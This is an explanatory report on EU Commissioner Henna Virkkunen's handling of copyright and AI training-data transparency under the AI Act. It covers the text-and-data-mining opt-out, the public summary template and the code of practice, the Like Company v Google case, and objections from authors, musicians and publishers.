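# Henna Virkkunen on copyright and AI training-data transparency under the EU AI Act

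## What is Virkkunen responsible for, and what does EU copyright law say about AI training?

Henna Virkkunen is a Finnish politician and a member of the European Commission, which proposes European Union laws and oversees their enforcement. Since December 2024 she has been its Executive Vice-President for Tech Sovereignty, Security and Democracy. That job gives her a central role in a dispute over generative AI. Companies train their models on huge collections of text, music and images. Much of this material is under copyright, and companies often use it without asking or paying the people who made it.

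Two EU laws govern the use of copyrighted works to train AI. The 2019 Copyright Directive sets out when a company may copy works for automated analysis. The 2024 AI Act adds duties for providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can perform many kinds of task, as large language models do. Providers are the companies or other bodies that develop these models and place them on the EU market. In July 2025 the Commission published a template for public summaries of training data and a voluntary code of practice to implement those duties.

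### Her office

Virkkunen worked as a journalist, served as a minister in Finland and then spent ten years in the European Parliament. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen gave her the digital portfolio in a mission letter (European Commission, 2024) and asked her to "consider the need to further improve the copyright framework". Von der Leyen also assigned her the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG Connect). DG Connect includes the Commission's Copyright Unit, according to COMMUNIA's *Key copyright insights from the hearings of the Commissioners-designate* (2024). It also includes the AI Office, which supervises GPAI providers. The mission letter is a better guide to Virkkunen's responsibilities than her official page, the European Commission's *Henna Virkkunen*, which does not list copyright among them.

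Virkkunen answers to Parliament for the AI Office. At her hearing she said it had 70 staff, with 130 expected the next year. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported a later parliamentary reply that gave the figure as more than 140. She takes decisions jointly with the other commissioners, as a college.

Glenn Micallef, the Commissioner for Intergenerational Fairness, Youth, Culture and Sport, is responsible for culture. According to the European Commission's *Glenn Micallef*, his tasks include improving artists' working conditions and developing a "Culture Compass", a framework for EU cultural policy. Tsimitakis (2024) reported in *Youngest EU Commissioner Glenn Micallef Tasked with Reshaping Cultural Agenda* that von der Leyen also asked him for an AI strategy for the cultural and creative industries. Authors worried about AI can therefore write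 to either commissioner, but Virkkunen is responsible for the copyright rules.

### What she promised in November 2024

Members of the European Parliament questioned Virkkunen on 12 November 2024, before she took office. In her opening statement, she said that she and the culture commissioner would make sure creators are rewarded for their work, "also in the age of AI" (European Parliament, *Confirmation hearing of Henna Virkkunen*, transcript, 2024).

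Virkkunen gave her fullest answer on copyright to Ilhan Kyuchyuk, chair of the Legal Affairs Committee. He asked whether the EU should help rightsholders (anyone who holds copyright or a related right, such as an author, a record label or a press publisher) to conclude licences with AI companies, or whether it should take "a novel approach". She called the existing rules balanced, said she wanted them fully implemented, and mentioned that rightsholders can opt out. She encouraged the two sides to reach agreement, for example through licensing, and said that "nobody should use other people's work and make business out of that without ...". She added that the Copyright Directive was due for evaluation in 2026, which would be the time to consider improvements, including fair remuneration.

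She repeated the principle in almost the same words to Emma Rafowicz, vice-chair of the Culture Committee, although that answer was mostly about online platforms. She said, for instance, that filmmakers should be able to see how their work performs on video services so they can negotiate better terms.

Virkkunen was more cautious in her written answers before the hearing, published as *Questionnaire to the Commissioner-designate*. She wrote that it was essential for the rules to work in practice, "particularly when rightsholders have reserved their rights". She supported a functioning market for licences, which should pay creators properly while giving AI providers, especially smaller European ones, competitive access to good data. She said the Commission "should investigate" whether licensing and mediation mechanisms could help the parties reach deals, and that any new measure would have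 to avoid "undue regulatory complexity".

COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain and wider access to culture, found nothing surprising in the hearings on copyright. That seems fair, since Virkkunen committed to the principle of compensation and to a date for discussing it, but did not promise a new law or a legal right to be paid.

### How Article 4 works

Under the EU's 2001 directive on copyright in the information society, rightsholders can authorise or prohibit reproduction of their works, whether temporary or permanent, in whole or in part. AI training involves this right from the start, because providers download and store works. They then clean and sort the files and convert the text into the numerical units that a model processes. This process creates copies, even if nobody reads them.

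Without an exception, then, the provider would need permission for each protected work. Article 4 of the Copyright Directive supplies one, the text and data mining exception. The directive defines text and data mining as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information, such as patterns, trends and correlations. Anyone may make copies for this purpose, businesses included, and keep them for as long as the mining requires. There are two conditions. The miner must have lawful access to the work, and the rightsholder must not have expressly reserved the right to mine it. (Article 3 contains a separate exception for scientific research by research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, which rightsholders cannot opt out of.)

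The reservation, commonly called the opt-out, has to be made "in an appropriate manner", which for works freely available online includes machine-readable means. Much of the argument over the code of practice is about what counts as appropriate in practice.

Take a novel whose publisher holds the relevant rights and has put the first three chapters on its website for anyone to read.

1. An AI provider's crawler, a program that collects web pages automatically, downloads the chapters for training. The provider has made a copy, so it needs either permission or an exception.
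2. The publisher has placed no reservation on the site. Access is lawful and, if Article 4 covers this kind of training, the provider may use the chapters. It owes the novelist and the publisher nothing, and it does not have to tell them.
3. The publisher now adds a machine-readable opt-out. For new copies the exception no longer applies. The provider must leave the chapters alone or obtain a licence, and the publisher can name a price or refuse.
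4. Suppose the provider instead takes the complete novel from a pirate library. Lawful access is missing, so Article 4 does not help, whether or not anyone opted out.

Article 4's condition applies to the copying, so an opt-out that arrives after step 2 does not obviously make the earlier copying unlawful. It also does not by itself remove anything from a finished model. A novelist who has signed over the rights may depend on the publisher to opt out, and on the contract for a share of any licence fee.

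In step 2 of the example, a company makes commercial use of somebody's work without compensation, which is lawful on the usual reading of Article 4. In the same answer to Parliament, Virkkunen endorsed both this system and the principle that such use should be compensated, which the system does not guarantee. Rightsholders who opt out can be paid through licensing if they find a willing buyer. For everyone else, compensation would require a change in the law.

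### The two duties in the AI Act

The AI Act builds on Article 4 without changing it. Since 2 August 2025, its Article 53(1) has imposed two copyright-related duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, including those that release their models as open source.

Article 53(1)(c) requires the provider to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular to "identify and comply with, including through state-of-the-art technologies" the opt-outs that rightsholders have made under Article 4. In step 3 of the example, the provider's crawler should detect the publisher's reservation because of this duty. The code of practice lists measures for meeting it.

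Copyright is territorial, and much AI training happens outside the EU, where European copyright law may not reach the copying. Under Recital 106 of the AI Act, a provider that offers its model in the EU should comply with this duty wherever the training took place. But recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, guide interpretation and do not create obligations of their own, so how far the AI Act extends European copyright rules abroad is open to argument.

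Article 53(1)(d) requires the provider to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training, following a template from the AI Office. The phrase is vague, and recital 107 sets out a compromise between two interests. Rightsholders need information to enforce their rights, since a novelist can hardly sue, or ask for a licence fee, without some idea of who used the book. Providers want to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and the mix of data behind a model can be commercially valuable. The recital therefore calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". In the recital's examples, the provider could list the main data collections, such as large databases or archives, and describe its other sources in narrative form.

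The novelist might learn from the summary that a provider used a certain collection of books or crawled the web on a large scale, but the recital does not call for a list of titles. The two sides have since fought over whether a summary at that level is enough to enforce anything.

Neither the duty to have a copyright policy nor the duty to publish a training-data summary creates a right to payment. A provider can meet both duties, respect every opt-out and still pay no one. A novelist can get paid through a licence, or through a court if the provider infringed copyright. Oversight by the AI Office does not replace a court case. Under recital 108, the office should check whether providers have met the two duties, but not assess each work in the training data for copyright compliance.

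### Does Article 4 cover generative AI at all?

Everything so far has assumed that training a generative model counts as text and data mining. The Court of Justice of the European Union, which has the final word on what EU law means, has never ruled on whether it does.

The wording of the directive favours the AI companies. Its phrase "any automated analytical technique" is very broad, and training does extract patterns and correlations from text. The AI Act supports the same reading, since it would be odd to make GPAI providers respect opt-outs from an exception that did not apply to them. Virkkunen assumes in her own answers that the exception applies.

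The case against applying the directive's text and data mining exception to generative AI training rests on the exception's purpose and the effect on rightsholders. Lawmakers agreed the directive in 2019, before generative AI was a mass product. Classic mining yields information about texts, such as how often a disease appears alongside a gene in medical papers, whereas a generative model can produce new texts that compete with the ones it learned from. EU law also subjects copyright exceptions to a "three-step test": they may apply only in special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the rightsholder's legitimate interests. Novelists could argue that applying the exception to AI training fails this test if a model's output replaces sales of their novels.

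A lot of money depends on whether Article 4 covers generative training. If it does, the opt-out is rightsholders' main bargaining tool. If it does not, providers that train in the EU need permission to use protected works even where rightsholders have not opted out.

### Like Company v Google

The first generative AI case to reach the Court of Justice of the European Union, C-250/25, raises this question, but probably not in a form that will settle it. Like Company, a Hungarian operator of news and other web portals, sued Google Ireland in a Budapest regional court over the Gemini chatbot. According to the Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the company alleges that Google trained Gemini's models on its articles. It also alleges that the chatbot reproduced the articles and made them available to the public between June 2023 and May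 2024.

The Hungarian court referred four questions to the EU Court of Justice. Two concern whether training falls within the publisher's exclusive right of reproduction and whether the text and data mining exception permits it. The other two concern the chatbot's answers. The publisher, Like Company, relies on the press publishers' right in Article 15 of the Copyright Directive, which covers online uses of press publications. Novelists do not have this right, so a win for the publisher on this ground would not apply directly to books or songs.

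On 3 November 2026, Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the judges to declare the two training questions inadmissible because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. An Advocate General is a member of the Court who proposes a solution before the judges decide. In his view, training is not an "online use" of a press publication in any case.

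He discussed the training questions anyway, but warned that some of his views on them were provisional. He concluded that training involves acts of reproduction. On the exception, he found that the three-step test "does not call for a different interpretation", and he saw neither a conflict with normal exploitation nor unreasonable prejudice to rightsholders. This suggests that Article 4 covers generative training. It is the strongest indication so far from inside the Court, but he thinks the judges should leave this part of the Opinion aside.

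He was more favourable to publishers on the chatbot's answers. Gemini can retrieve web pages when a user asks a question and base its reply on them. According to Rijo's (2026) summary of the Opinion, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, this can infringe the press publishers' right when the answer lets readers skip the article or when the system scrapes past a paywall. Facts remain free for anyone to use.

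Both the Opinion and the case have drawn criticism that bears on Virkkunen's hopes for licensing. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counted 34 premises about markets in the Opinion, 18 of them without a source. The central premise is that publishers can bargain with AI companies, but no competition authority has found that they can. The same doubt applies to opt-outs, because refusing permission brings in money only if the provider needs the work enough to pay for it.

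The European Copyright Society, a group of copyright scholars, urged caution in its *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* and called the Hungarian reference factually unclear. It warned that a rash ruling could push Europe towards a licensing economy in which mostly non-European multinationals sell AI as a service, while creators' consent and their share of the revenue remain unresolved. Virkkunen had touched on a related risk in her written answers, when she asked for licensing terms that smaller European providers could afford.

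The Opinion does not bind the judges. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* (2026) lists the case as under deliberation, and no judgment had appeared by early December 2026. If the Court follows Szpunar on admissibility, it will rule on the chatbot's answers and leave the question about Article 4 and training for a later case.

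## What must AI companies disclose about their training data and do about copyright?

The Commission published the code of practice on 10 July 2025 and the template on 24 July. Providers must use the template, but the code is voluntary, as Clifford Chance's *Copyright compliance under the EU AI Act for GPAI model providers* (2025) points out. A provider that does not sign the code must show some other way of meeting its duty to have a copyright policy.

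In a statement issued when the template came out, Virkkunen described the template as an easy-to-use document that would help providers comply with the AI Act, and said this would build trust in AI. Her statement addresses the companies that fill in the template, not the rightsholders who are supposed to use the result.

### The three parts of the template

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the template a "common minimal baseline", so providers may disclose more. A summary covers every stage of training, from initial training on very large datasets to later fine-tuning, and includes uncopyrighted material.

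The first part identifies the provider and the model and gives the size of the training data in broad ranges. For text, the provider ticks one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The provider also describes the kinds of content, such as fiction or press articles, and the languages.

The second part lists the data sources and is the one that matters most to rightsholders. The level of detail depends on the source:

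| Data source | What the provider must name | What it may describe in general terms |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets, free to download | Each "large" dataset, with a link if there is one | All smaller datasets |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | No licensor or dataset; only whether licences exist and for which media | Anything further is optional |
| Other private datasets | The main ones that are already publicly known | The content of the rest |
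| Scraped websites | The crawlers, the collection period and the top domains | The types of content and website |
| User data | Whether it trained on users' exchanges with the model or on data from its other services | The services that supplied the data |
| Synthetic data, made by AI | Any general-purpose models on the market that produced it | Other models, including the provider's own unreleased ones |

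A last category takes in everything else, such as paper books that the provider has scanned itself. A narrative description is enough for those.

In the third part, the provider explains how it respected opt-outs before and during data collection and which opt-out protocols it honours. It also describes in general terms how it keeps illegal content out of the training data.

The Commission asks for little information about licensed data on the grounds that rightsholders are parties to the contracts and know what they agreed to. That is true of a publisher, but a novelist whose publisher has licensed its whole catalogue may know much less and will not learn more from the summary.

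### When is a public dataset "large"?

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of the same type (text, images, audio or video) used in training. Providers measure this after cleaning and filtering the data, and may not split a dataset to stay under the threshold.

Because the threshold is relative, it rises with the amount of training data. Suppose a provider trains on 10 trillion tokens of text from public datasets. It must then name only the datasets that exceed 300 billion tokens. A free collection of 100,000 novels, at roughly 130,000 tokens each, comes to 13 billion tokens, or 0.13% of the total. The provider can cover that collection with a general description of its smaller datasets, even though it may be the most important item in the training data to a novelist.

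### The domain rule

The template requires a provider to list the domain names, such as "example.com", of websites that it scraped or had someone scrape on its behalf. The provider must list the top 10% of all these domains, ranked by how much content it took from each. Small and medium-sized firms list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

Take a provider that has scraped 1,000,000 domains. A large company must list 100,000 of them. For a small firm, 5% would be 50,000, so the lower figure applies and it lists 1,000. (The 5% figure only matters for small firms that scraped fewer than 20,000 domains.)

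A photographer, for example, might show 200 pictures on her own website. News sites, picture libraries and social networks each supply far more material, so her site might rank 400,000th. It would then appear on neither list, even if the provider had copied every picture on it. The 100,000 listed domains probably account for most of the scraped content by volume, so the list is useful for understanding the model but much less useful for someone who wants to know about one small site.

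She could also fail to find her work on a list that covers it. Providers give only the main domain, so if she hosts her portfolio on a large platform, she will see the platform's name but nothing about her pages. The rule also does not apply to web pages from ready-made public datasets. The best known is Common Crawl, a regularly updated copy of a large part of the web. A provider that takes her pictures from Common Crawl has to name the dataset if it is large enough, but not the sites in it.

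### What the summary leaves out

Providers do not have to identify individual works. The Commission argues in its notice that this would go beyond the "summary" that the AI Act requires. Creative-sector groups reject that limit, and Parliament has since called for itemised lists.

The required disclosures also leave out the exact mix of data, to protect trade secrets. A reader can learn that a model used both Common Crawl and licensed journalism, but not whether the journalism made up 1% of the text or 20%.

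The compulsory fields also do not cover material that a model retrieves while answering a question, unless the model also learns from it, though providers may disclose such material voluntarily. Advocate General Szpunar sided with publishers on this kind of use in the Like Company case. A newspaper worried about chatbots that summarise today's articles will therefore find little in a training summary, although the notice states that retrieved material can strongly influence the answers.

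For domains not on the list, the notice recommends an "upon request" route. The photographer could ask the provider whether it scraped her site and used the content for training, and the provider should answer in good faith. But replying is voluntary, with no deadline and no penalty for ignoring her. The notice otherwise points to mediation and the courts, which can order a company to hand over information in an infringement case. Going to court is expensive, and she would have to start a case without the information she wants.

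### The code's copyright chapter

The copyright chapter contains one commitment, to have a copyright policy, and five measures for carrying it out.

Under measure 1.1, signatories set out their copyright policy in a single document, keep it up to date and make named people or teams responsible for it. The code encourages them to publish a summary but does not require it.

Measure 1.2, on lawful access, bars signatories from getting around paywalls or other technical barriers when they crawl the web. They must also exclude websites that courts or public authorities in the EU or the European Economic Area have recognised as persistent, commercial-scale infringers. This exclusion covers pirate libraries that have been recognised as such, but not those that no court or authority has acted against yet.

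Under Measure 1.3, signatories' crawlers must follow robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner tells crawlers which pages to leave alone. Signatories must also respect other machine-readable opt-outs, such as those in a picture's metadata, if a standards body has adopted the format or if it is state of the art and widely used by rightsholders. They must publish information about their crawlers and offer rightsholders a way to receive updates automatically.

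The robots.txt requirement is clear enough that compliance can be checked, but only the person who controls a website can edit the file. If a magazine publishes the photographer's pictures, she depends on the magazine's settings or on metadata that crawlers may not yet have to recognise. The code also states that rightsholders remain free to opt out in any other appropriate way, but it leaves open what a provider must do about an opt-out that its crawler cannot read.

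Measure 1.4 concerns a model's output rather than its training. Signatories must use proportionate technical safeguards to prevent their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way. They must also prohibit infringing uses in their terms of use or, for open-source models, warn against them in the documentation.

Under Measure 1.5, each signatory names a contact point and accepts electronic complaints from rightsholders and their representatives, including collective management organisations, which license works on behalf of many rightsholders. The signatory must handle complaints diligently and within a reasonable time, but may disregard manifestly unfounded ones. A complaint must concern a breach of the code's copyright commitments, so an author's complaint that a company used their book without paying them would not be enough by itself.

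Measures 1.2 and 1.3 apply to web crawling. They do not directly cover datasets that a provider buys or downloads ready-made, but copyright law and the AI Act's general duty still apply to those datasets.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code in summer 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Both xAI and Meta must still comply with the Act's copyright duties.

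### Deadlines and fines

Three dates matter:

- **2 August 2025:** the duties began to apply. A provider that releases a new model must publish the summary by the day the model goes on the EU market, and update it every six months, or sooner after a major change, if further training makes that necessary.
- **2 August 2026:** the AI Office gained the power to enforce them.
- **2 August 2027:** providers must have published summaries for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. If they cannot recover some of the information about these older models without disproportionate effort, they may leave gaps but must explain them.

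The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the AI Act in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems but does not seem to have changed any of these three dates. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that enforcement began on schedule, and researchers who track the summaries were still using the 2027 deadline in August.

Open Future, a digital policy think tank, warned in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that companies might present new versions as updates of models released before August 2025 to qualify for the later deadline, and so put off disclosure for up to two years.

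A provider that breaks the summary rules can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore EUR 15 million for a company with a turnover below EUR 500 million, and EUR 300 million for one with a turnover of EUR 10 billion.

The AI Office can also order a provider to correct its summary. It does not assess individual works, so if the photographer complained that a provider had ignored her opt-out, the office could examine the provider's copyright policy but would not rule on the copying of her pictures.

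### What companies have published

For most of the first year, the largest providers published very little. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duty took effect. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that OpenAI, Google and Mistral, which had all signed the code, gave only brief descriptions of their new models' training data, with far less detail than the template requires.

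Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) conducted the first systematic study, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. They divided the template into 242 checks, such as whether the provider gives its name and whether it gives its contact details. One researcher marked each check as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient, and a second verified the marks. They gave the important checks more weight and combined the results into two scores, one for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and one for usefulness (whether readers can find and understand it).

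A search in January 2026 found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. It did find four from smaller organisations, plus a similar document from Microsoft for its Phi-4 model. Apertus, a family of models from the Swiss AI Initiative, scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Phi-4 scored lowest, with 33% and 25%. Microsoft had answered a question about data sources by saying that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

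The study shows that a small organisation can fill in the form properly, but it is weaker evidence about the hardest part, the list of scraped domains. Bria AI received an A for usefulness, but it reported only licensed data, about which the template requires very little. Only one of the four labelled summaries, for the Polish model Bielik, seems to cover much data scraped by the provider, and its section on that data scored 51% for usefulness. The researchers also acknowledge that they had not tested their scoring with rightsholders.

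The large companies began to publish summaries as enforcement approached. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, three days before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers and more than seven months after the model's release. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that the same research team had found 39 summaries by 7 August. By early December, the running list in the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* had reached 80, of which the team had graded 64.

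All the large providers that had nothing to show in January now appear on the list, mostly with mediocre grades. These are examples, with the grade for transparency first and usefulness second:

| Provider | Graded summary | Example of a model listed as missing one |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 (C, D+) | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro (C+, C) | Veo 3.1 |
| Meta | Muse Spark (C, D+) | None listed |
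| Microsoft | MAI Code 1.1 Flash (C+, C) | VITRA |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 (C, C) | Devstral 2 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra (C+, D+) | Sora 2 |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 (C, C) | None listed |

The team lists 46 models as missing a summary, including the video generators Veo and Sora. It calls its analysis preliminary, and some of the gaps may be legitimate, because one summary can cover several models trained on the same data.

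The August finding that no provider had named the websites it crawled matters more than the grades. Some providers also did not name their crawlers, so website owners would not know which ones to block. Several mentioned Common Crawl without saying which edition they had used. Knowing the edition would let a rightsholder work out which pages were in it.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is one example of these disclosures. It is dated 2 September 2026, the day before the model went on the EU market, so it was on time. It reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than 1 billion images and more than 1 million hours each of audio and video. It names one public dataset, Common Crawl, and one crawler, GPTBot. For the template's yes-or-no question about whether it has licences from rightsholders, OpenAI added a third box, "Other", ticked it, and wrote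 of "broad partnerships" that may include access to archives.

In the field for domain names, OpenAI gives only categories, such as research repositories, government resources and "community and general-interest sites". It might defend this by citing the Commission's notice, which refers to listing domains "in a summarised narrative form". But the template calls for the top 10% of domain names, gives "example.com" as a model and suggests attaching the list as a file, so on that wording OpenAI's answer falls short. The photographer in the example would not find their site there even if it ranked first.

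OpenAI discloses more about opt-outs. It says GPTBot is designed to respect robots.txt and not to get around paywalls, and that the company applies opt-out signals, where available, to public web datasets. It uses a list from the US Trade Representative as a signal to help filter out pirate sites. The code refers instead to findings by European courts and authorities, which may not cover the same sites.

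### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers. He described the office's approach before then as very cooperative. The office has also opened a complaint tool and a channel for whistleblowers.

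Regulators asked more than 30 AI companies to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered its informal questions about copyright. She did not name them.

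By that description, the Commission was first pursuing companies that had published nothing or had not replied. A harder test is whether it will also act against published summaries that leave out the domain names, an issue that affects most of the large providers. Companies must answer a formal request. If they do not, the Commission can send a second one, and ignoring that can lead to a fine. In early December 2026 the AI Accountability Lab still described the office as investigating compliance with the summary rules, and no fine had been reported.

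## Why do authors, musicians and publishers object, and how has Virkkunen answered?

Creative-sector groups first wrote to Virkkunen on 27 January 2025, less than two months after she took office, while experts were still drafting the code of practice. Sixteen organisations signed the letter, which appears in IMPALA's *Coalition of rightholder organisations share serious concerns about the 2nd draft* (2025). They included the Federation of European Publishers, News Media Europe, the recording industry federation IFPI, and GESAC, which represents authors' and composers' societies. Most of the signatories represent businesses that own or license rights.

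Individual creators sent their own letter to both Virkkunen and Micallef on 17 February. Its 15 signatories, listed in AEPO-ARTIS's *‘General-Purpose AI Code of Practice’-Joint letter from authors and performers* (2025), included the European Writers' Council, the European Composer and Songwriter Alliance and the International Federation of Musicians. AEPO-ARTIS represents performers' collective management organisations. The creators reminded Virkkunen of her statement at her hearing that nobody should make a business out of other people's work without compensation, and asked for a meeting.

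A joint statement followed on 28 March. On 12 May a coalition of 18 book, film, music, broadcasting and sports organisations bypassed the Commission and appealed to Parliament and the member states (Creativity Works!, *Creative & cultural sectors signal profound concerns and call on co-legislators*, 2025). After the final code and template were published, 40 organisations rejected both on 30 July in a statement on the website of European Visual Artists (2025). The signatories, who included writers, performers, press publishers and record labels, called the outcome "a betrayal of the EU AI Act's objectives".

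Virkkunen does not seem to have replied publicly to any of these letters. She has addressed some of the objections in a parliamentary answer and in a letter to the French National Assembly. In May 2026 she told culture ministers that the Commission was "very well aware" of creators' difficulties in controlling the use of their works, according to Agence Europe's *Eight EU countries in favour of fair remuneration for AI*. The most detailed replies are in a Commission document that does not bear her name.

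### Can rightsholders tell whether a company used their work?

The groups object to the template mainly because they will not be able to learn from a summary whether a provider trained on a particular book, song or article. Creativity Works! gave the example of Books3, a free dataset of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several AI developers used. The draft template would have required providers to name only the top 10% of domains and any dataset that made up more than 5% of the training data. The coalition wrote that under such thresholds the use of Books3 "would have gone undetected", and that companies could split their data into smaller sets to stay below 5%.

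The final template partly meets this criticism, since the threshold for public datasets is now 3% and providers may not split a dataset to stay below it. But Books3 would still fall below the threshold for a large model. At roughly 130,000 tokens per book, it contains about 25 billion tokens, which exceeds 3% only if the provider used less than about 830 billion tokens of public text.

"Undetected" is a little too strong, though. Meta named Books3 in a 2023 research paper about its first Llama model, and providers can still disclose more than the template requires. They have had less reason to since authors began suing them.

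Writers and journalists made similar complaints about the final text. The European Writers’ Council's secretary general argued in *EWC’S Position on the GPAI Code of Practice and the Template* (2025) that the template prevents authors from enforcing their rights because it does not require companies to document individual titles. In the European Federation of Journalists' *AI* (2025), Hanna Möllers of the German journalists' association said the AI Office was giving authors "stones instead of bread". The federation also claimed that companies could avoid their obligations by invoking trade secrets. That seems less accurate, because the template mainly protects trade secrets by requiring less information.

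The Commission holds that the AI Act requires a summary, not an inventory, and that trade secrets must be protected. Its 2026 *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright*, which does not carry Virkkunen's name, says summaries would let rightsholders "better assess what data modalities and type of content was used". Virkkunen's October 2025 letter to the French National Assembly made the similarly modest claim that the template would help rightsholders better understand the sources and types of content.

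The Commission therefore hardly disputes the groups' factual point, but it does dispute their view that the law entitles them to more. It has since promised to explore "complementary mechanisms" to help rightsholders get the information they need for licensing and enforcement.

Some defenders of AI companies also acknowledge the problem. ITIF, a US think tank, defends the text and data mining exception in its *Comments to European Commission Regarding the Copyright Environment in Europe* (2026). But it lists among rightsholders' legitimate concerns that it is difficult to establish whether an AI system infringed copyright in a specific work.

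The summaries may also have to serve a larger purpose than the Commission planned. According to Cornelißen's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), Advocate General Szpunar pointed to them when he considered how rightsholders could check that companies respect their opt-outs. The summaries are of little use for such checks while providers leave out the domain names.

### Opting out without control of the files

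The groups also argue that the opt-out does not work in practice. The signatories of the January letter complained that robots.txt requires rightsholders to block crawlers one by one. They wanted the code either to drop robots.txt or to make clear that it is only one way of opting out, since the Copyright Directive does not prescribe a technology. The final code allows other methods, but robots.txt is the only standard it names. The European Writers’ Council also objected that providers do not have to confirm to authors that their opt-outs have been registered.

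Opting out is harder for performers because the label and its distributors decide where a recording appears and what metadata goes with it. A violinist who plays on an album can opt out through her collective management organisation, but a crawler that finds the file on a streaming site or a fan page won't detect that. AEPO-ARTIS's *Commission states that GPAI models trained without respecting rights reservations cannot be* describes this difficulty and notes that a collective announcement does not solve it. The group wants the Commission to make producers and distributors pass on performers' opt-outs.

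The Commission has responded with two projects. One is a process to agree on which machine-readable opt-outs AI companies should recognise. According to the law firm CMS, the Commission invited AI providers, rightsholders and standards bodies to comment by 23 January 2026. Companies that signed the code have committed to respect the formats the process identifies. This could help a photographer whose pictures carry an opt-out in their metadata, but it would help the violinist only if the record label attached one to the recording.

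The other project is a study of an opt-out registry. The French Assemblée nationale had called for a central EU register run by a trusted third party. In the Commission's reply of 27 October 2025, Virkkunen and her fellow commissioner Maroš Šefčovič wrote that a feasibility study was under way (European Commission, 2025). They also wrote that a licensing market could not develop unless the opt-out worked better, which comes close to admitting that it did not yet work well enough.

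By spring 2026 the Commission was finalising the study, which looks at digital fingerprinting. In principle, this would work as follows:

1. Software computes a fingerprint from the recording itself.
2. The violinist's collective management organisation enters the fingerprint in the registry, together with her opt-out.
3. An AI provider computes fingerprints for the files it has collected and removes those that match.

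The match does not depend on where the provider found the file or whether anyone removed its metadata, so this is the only proposal so far that addresses the performers' problem directly. It would still work only if providers checked the registry and somebody registered the works. The EU could not simply make registration compulsory, because the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, does not allow countries to make protection depend on formalities such as registration. The Commission therefore describes the registry as a complementary tool and says it must not circumvent the EU's obligations under Berne.

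Technology companies and the courts may move faster than the Commission. Cornelißen reported in November 2026 that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intended to respect a common robots.txt signal against AI training, so website owners would not have to block each crawler separately. Szpunar thought that even a reservation in a website's terms of use could be valid if current crawlers can reliably understand it. If the Court ever adopts that view, authors will be able to opt out more easily on sites they control, but performers will gain little.

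The two sides partly agree on what is missing. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief with funding from Meta, defends the opt-out as a compromise but argues that it needs standardised, machine-readable reservations and clear criteria for when they are valid.

### Did the drafting favour technology companies?

The European Writers' Council called the drafting process "a pseudo-democratic illusion". Its representatives, who sat in all four working groups, alleged that AI providers had separate, regular informal talks with the drafters and received the final draft before the member states had seen it. More than 1,400 organisations and individuals took part, and the council complained that it could not tell whom many of them represented. The council says that it and federations of journalists and translators regularly contacted Virkkunen about this.

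The council published no documents or dates to support its account of the private talks. A regulator has good reason to talk to the companies it wants to sign a voluntary code, but showing them the final draft before the member states saw it would be harder to defend.

The Commission presents the process as open to all sides, with independent experts doing the drafting. Officials involved in the drafting told Kroet (*Generative AI code contradicts copyright law, industry says*) that the rules had to be abstract because they would apply to many sectors, from music to text. This explains some of the vague wording but does not address the complaint about unequal access.

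Another way to judge the process is to compare what the groups criticised in the drafts with what they got:

| Criticism of the drafts | Final text |
|---|---|
| Providers need only make "reasonable" efforts to ensure lawful access | Signatories commit not to get around paywalls and similar barriers |
| Weak wording on pirate sites and a narrow definition of them | Signatories must exclude such sites, but only recognised, persistent, commercial-scale infringers |
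| Special status for robots.txt | Largely unchanged, though some other formats also count |
| Providers need only seek assurances from suppliers of ready-made datasets | No specific measure on these datasets |
| Providers name only datasets above 5%, and can split them | Threshold of 3%, and no splitting |
| Large providers list only the top 10% of domains | Unchanged |

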